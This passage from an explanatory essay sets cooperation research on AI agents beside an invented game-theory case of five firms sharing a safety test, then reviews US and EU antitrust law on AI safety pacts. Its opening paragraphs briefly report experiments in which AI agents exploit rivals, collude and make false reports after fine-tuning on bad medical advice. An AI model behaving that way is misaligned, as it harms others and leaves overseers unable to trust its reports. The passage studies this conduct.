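Developers can also try to train models to cooperate without special instructions. Tewolde and colleagues object that this relies on every developer and user choosing to do it, and that competition then works against the agents that cooperate. The earnings in the moral settings support this objection, because the agents that behaved best were the easiest to exploit. Rules that make cooperation profitable do not depend on each agent's character, and owners have no reason to replace agents that follow them.

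But somebody has to build such rules, observe what agents do and have the power to enforce the consequences. A trained disposition, by contrast, stays with the agent even where nobody is watching. Without governance, the Gemini agents in Bojja and E's market still preyed on their rival only about 13% of the time, which Bojja and E attribute to the models' earlier training. Training can also undermine rules, as when agents fine-tuned on bad medical advice made false reports.

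The position paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* (2026) argues that researchers should test models together with the rules they will operate under, since well-behaved agents can still produce harmful results as a group. It calls for penalties that agents understand and that are proportionate and reversible, rather than simply more punishment. The collusion experiment had some of these features, since its fines started small and firms could clear their records.

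Newer models have since replaced all the leading ones in these experiments, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the collusion study and GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash in CoopEval. The results may not carry over unchanged, because differences between models have not followed a simple trend. In CoopEval, models newer than GPT-4o cooperated less than it did when no mechanism was available, but much more when they could use a mediator. Two recent Claude models could partly persuade an outsider to show restraint where other models could not.

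Team failures also persist in more capable models. Mythos Preview had the widest gap between teams and single agents in the sepsis task but the narrowest, 3 points, in the news task. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that a company cannot predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or assume that results from one task will hold for another. The safest course is to test the same models, in the same numbers and under the same rules, that the company intends to use, and to include at least one agent that tries to cheat.

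## Choosing and combining mechanisms in a worked case

Real rivals usually need more than one mechanism, and each one adds costs. In an invented example, five firms sell the same kind of risky product and are considering a shared safety test. Each firm that runs the test spends 6.5 million a year on it and makes accidents rarer, which keeps customers buying from the whole industry and is worth 2.5 million a year to each of the five firms.

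| Firms that test | Each tester earns | Each skipper earns |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | – |
| 4 | 7.5 | 14 |
| 3 | 5 | 11.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | 6.5 |
| 0 | – | 4 |

A firm earns 4 more by skipping testing, no matter how many of its rivals test. But each firm earns 10 if everyone tests and only 4 if nobody does, so this is a social dilemma.

The firms should first try a public label that shows customers which products have passed, because it costs little. A firm that skipped testing alone might then lose enough sales to earn less than 10. The game would become a stag hunt, and firms that trusted one another would test without further pressure. Suppose, though, that untested products keep selling as well as tested ones, so the label fails.

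### Yearly checks

The firms agree to test every year and to stop permanently once any of them skips. If a skip is discovered within a year, the formula for repeated dealings gives a threshold of (14 − 10)/(14 − 4), so testing is worthwhile if δ is at least 0.4. If discovery takes three years, δ³ must be at least 0.4, so δ must be at least about 0.74.

A settled industry with a δ of 0.85 could use either schedule. But these firms think one of them may soon gain a decisive lead. They value next year's profit at 90% of this year's and see a 45% chance that the contest will end before then, which gives a δ of about 0.5. The table shows the total value of a firm's present and future profits at this δ.

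| What the firm does | Total value |
|---|---|
| Keeps testing | 20 |
| Skips, and the others respond after one year | 18 |
| Skips, and the others respond after two years | 23 |
| Skips, and the others respond after three years | 25.5 |

The break-even delay here is about 16 months, so yearly checks are enough but checks every three years are not. Even a yearly inspection is too slow if its results take another six months to come out.

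Inspections cost money too. At a δ of 0.5, each firm can spend up to 2 a year on them before skipping becomes the better choice. Retaliation costs more, because if the four honest firms stop testing, their earnings drop from 7.5 to 4 each and customers can no longer buy a tested product.

The checks are failing if a second team repeats some of them without warning and finds skipped tests that the inspectors missed. They are also too weak if skipping tests can win the contest. If skipping brings a chance q of earning 14 in every later year, the threshold becomes 0.4/(1 − q). Once q passes 20%, yearly checks no longer sustain the agreement.

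### A penalty

So far the inspectors have caught every breach. If they catch only half of breaches each year, a firm that skips testing until they catch it can expect 21.3 in total, more than the 20 it would get by testing.

The firms therefore add a fine. With a 50% chance of detection, it must exceed 8 to outweigh the gain of 4. A fine this large works even in the last year of the contest, and the honest firms can keep testing after a breach. If they also keep their threat to stop, a fine just above 2 is enough, but then they must be ready to carry out the threat.

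Inspectors will sometimes fine honest firms by mistake. If this happens to 5% of honest firms a year, the fine must exceed 8.9, because a firm that tests can no longer be sure of avoiding it. A fine of 9 then costs an honest firm 0.45 a year on average.

A firm that pays the fine every other year and keeps skipping is treating the fine as a price. If the second team keeps finding breaches but nobody pays a fine, the enforcer has given up.

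### A deposit

The firm that wins the contest may refuse to pay a fine, and a firm that loses may be unable to. So each firm deposits 9 with an escrow holder, who keeps the money until inspectors have checked the firm's final year. If the holder returned the deposit earlier, a firm could take it back and then skip.

If the money could earn 10% elsewhere, the deposit costs each firm 0.9 a year, much less than the 6 a year each gains when everybody tests. But a small newcomer may struggle to raise the deposit, which would protect the established firms from competition.

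A deposit stops deterring a firm when the gain from skipping becomes too large. If the market expands and that gain rises from 4 to 6, each firm must deposit more than 12. A firm certain that skipping would bring a permanent lead would also gain 4 in every later year, worth 8 in total, so only a deposit above 16 would deter it. A firm that resists topping up its deposit, or asks for it back shortly before a launch, deserves a closer look.

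### A sixth firm

Suppose a sixth firm enters and refuses to test, and its lower costs let it take 1 a year in profit from each of the five members. Assume also that a member that skips testing can match the sixth firm's prices, and that the sixth firm loses its advantage if everybody skips. Members that test now earn 9 a year instead of 10, and the gain from skipping rises to 5. The threshold for δ rises to exactly 0.5, so yearly checks barely work, and the deposit must exceed 10 instead of 8.

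The five firms could tolerate a sixth that took more, as long as they raised their deposits to match. They would still earn more if they all tested than if they all skipped testing, provided the sixth firm took less than 6 from each.

Bringing the sixth firm in is harder. It saves 4 by not testing and takes 5 from the others, so staying outside must cost it more than 9 a year. Large customers or insurers could each decide to accept only tested products. That might raise prices for their own customers, and the sixth firm might still find buyers elsewhere. The approach is failing if the sixth firm's market share keeps growing, or if a member moves its newest product into a subsidiary that never signed.

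### Where the appeal helps

An appeal cannot remove the gain of 4, but it can get the firms to agree on what they are testing for. An inspector cannot check compliance with a phrase like "test responsibly". If a proposal names the test, the pass mark and the date, the firms can accept or amend it.

Appeals can also make a firm more confident that its rivals will cooperate. Suppose yearly checks catch every breach, there is no fine, and a firm thinks the other four will either all follow the agreement or all skip. At a δ of 0.5, it should test only if it is at least two-thirds sure that they will follow it. If it is 50% sure, skipping is worth 13 and testing 12, but if it is 80% sure, testing is worth 16.8 and skipping 16. A public promise by all five on the same day could raise its confidence enough to make testing the better choice.

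An appeal alone may achieve little. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training new models for six months. Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that tens of thousands of people signed but no lab paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

Finally, firms may accept penalties more readily if they have heard the reasons and voted for them, as Ostrom's most successful groups did. The appeal costs almost nothing, but it can lose its effect. It has probably failed if the firms keep praising the test while cutting its budget.

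### The order of steps

A firm that starts by demanding large fines will have trouble, because nobody yet knows how often the inspectors are right. A better order is:

1. Get legal advice before discussing terms with rivals.
2. Write a test that an outsider can mark as passed or failed.
3. Run a trial year of inspections without fines, and use a second team to estimate how many breaches the inspectors miss and how often they accuse the innocent.
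4. Set the fine and the deposit from those figures, in an agreement that binds nobody until all five have signed.
5. Approach outsiders once the test has a record to show them.

Other rivalries will need a different mixture.

| Feature of the situation | Where to start |
|---|---|
| Each would cooperate if sure that the others would | A specific proposal that binds only once enough have signed |
| The same few rivals will meet for years and quickly see a breach | Retaliation in kind |
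| Partners change often | A shared record of each actor's conduct |
| Breaches are easy to hide | Independent inspectors, whom the firms pay from a common fund |
| The contest may end soon, or a cheat may be unable to pay | Deposits |
| One breach could win everything or cause a disaster | Official approval before anyone acts |
| Outsiders can take the business | A minimum number of members, then limits on outsiders' access |
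| The harm falls mainly on the public | Law and a public regulator |

### The same tools in a cartel

If we replace the safety test with a secret agreement to keep prices high, the main payoffs can stay the same. Each firm earns 10 if all five keep their prices up, 14 if it alone undercuts the others, and 4 if they all compete. Quick detection, fines and deposits would hold this cartel together too, and customers would pay higher prices as a result.

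We therefore cannot judge from the firms' profits whether an agreement is good for anyone else. In the safety case, the extra 6 per firm should come from avoiding accidents. If prices rise and accidents do not become less frequent, the agreement is acting as a cartel at customers' expense, whatever the firms intended.

Competition authorities try to make cartels unstable by rewarding members who betray them. In the United States, the first member to confess can escape prosecution. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that a Justice Department official urged companies to reserve their place in the queue before finishing their own investigations.

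### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harm to it. But they condemn price fixing and plain limits on output without considering any justification. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause in AI development as a limit on output.

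A safety motive may not help even under the rule of reason. An engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient toward a pause that prevents a catastrophe, but a company's lawyers may not want to spend years in litigation to test this.

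Legal risk depends heavily on the design. A firm that pauses on its own runs little risk because it has made no agreement with anyone. Firms could also each sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which Felstead considers easier to defend than a formal pact. But the features that make a pact work, such as verification and consequences for cheating, also help prove that it exists. Felstead's reasoning, together with the general rules on boycotts and information sharing, gives a rough ranking for the five firms.

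| What the firms might do | Legal risk in the US |
|---|---|
| Publish a test that anyone may use, and each decide alone whether to run it | Low |
| Sign separate contracts with one auditor | Moderate |
| Jointly promise not to sell untested products, with fines and deposits | High if a court sees a limit on output |
| Jointly refuse to deal with the sixth firm | High |
| Exchange prices or launch plans while discussing the test | High |

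Public appeals can also create legal risk. Amodei published his call to pace the frontier on 12 September 2026, and six days later four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and describes the alleged agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs cite Amodei's statement that some safety discussions would need an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk.

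The subscribers argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. The subscribers' claims are still allegations, and rivals can agree with an essay without agreeing to do anything.

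US companies have little current guidance on collaborating with competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on the subject in December 2024 and asked the public in February 2026 what should replace them, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). The old guidelines included "antitrust safety zones" to make the law more predictable, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Several respondents to the inquiry asked the agencies to protect joint safety work between AI labs. The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

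Firms can meanwhile describe their plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Either way, the agency tells them how it views the plan, but customers can still sue for three times their losses, and state attorneys general can also sue.

In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of antitrust experts from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, mostly opposed an exemption for AI companies but wanted more guidance of this kind. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

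Officials in Washington are suspicious of broader antitrust exemptions. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while seeking exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Some senators had sought a narrower exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

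European Union law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts those that meet four conditions. The agreement must bring real improvements, give consumers a fair share of them, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors generally accept a technical standard if the process is open and transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can use the standard on fair terms. The guidelines have a chapter on environmental and social standards, but none on AI safety.

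A published, voluntary test would fit these guidelines well. Fines, deposits and a ban on untested products would go further, so the five firms would probably have to show that they met the four conditions. They should not expect sympathy for a slowdown, since the EU's antitrust chief has argued that competition between AI companies reduces risk (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

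### What public oversight adds

A law requiring the test would solve several of the five firms' problems. As Felstead points out, companies that obey a legal mandate are not conspiring with one another. The mandate would also cover the sixth firm, so the gain from skipping the test would fall from 5 back to 4. Public inspectors could examine every firm's confidential plans without showing them to its rivals. And the firms could not agree to drop the test when it became expensive.

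In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants outside evaluators to work alongside employees inside AI companies. He notes a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks to work with staff in the same way.

But a leading firm may want rules that preserve its lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf asks whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed slowing it. The five firms would likewise benefit from a test that cost newcomers more than it cost them.

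Inspectors also cost public money, and a test fixed in law may go out of date as products change. Oversight is failing if every product passes, accidents continue and no new firm enters the market. The regulator should publish its results, including how often the second team disagrees with the inspectors, so that people can see whether this is happening.
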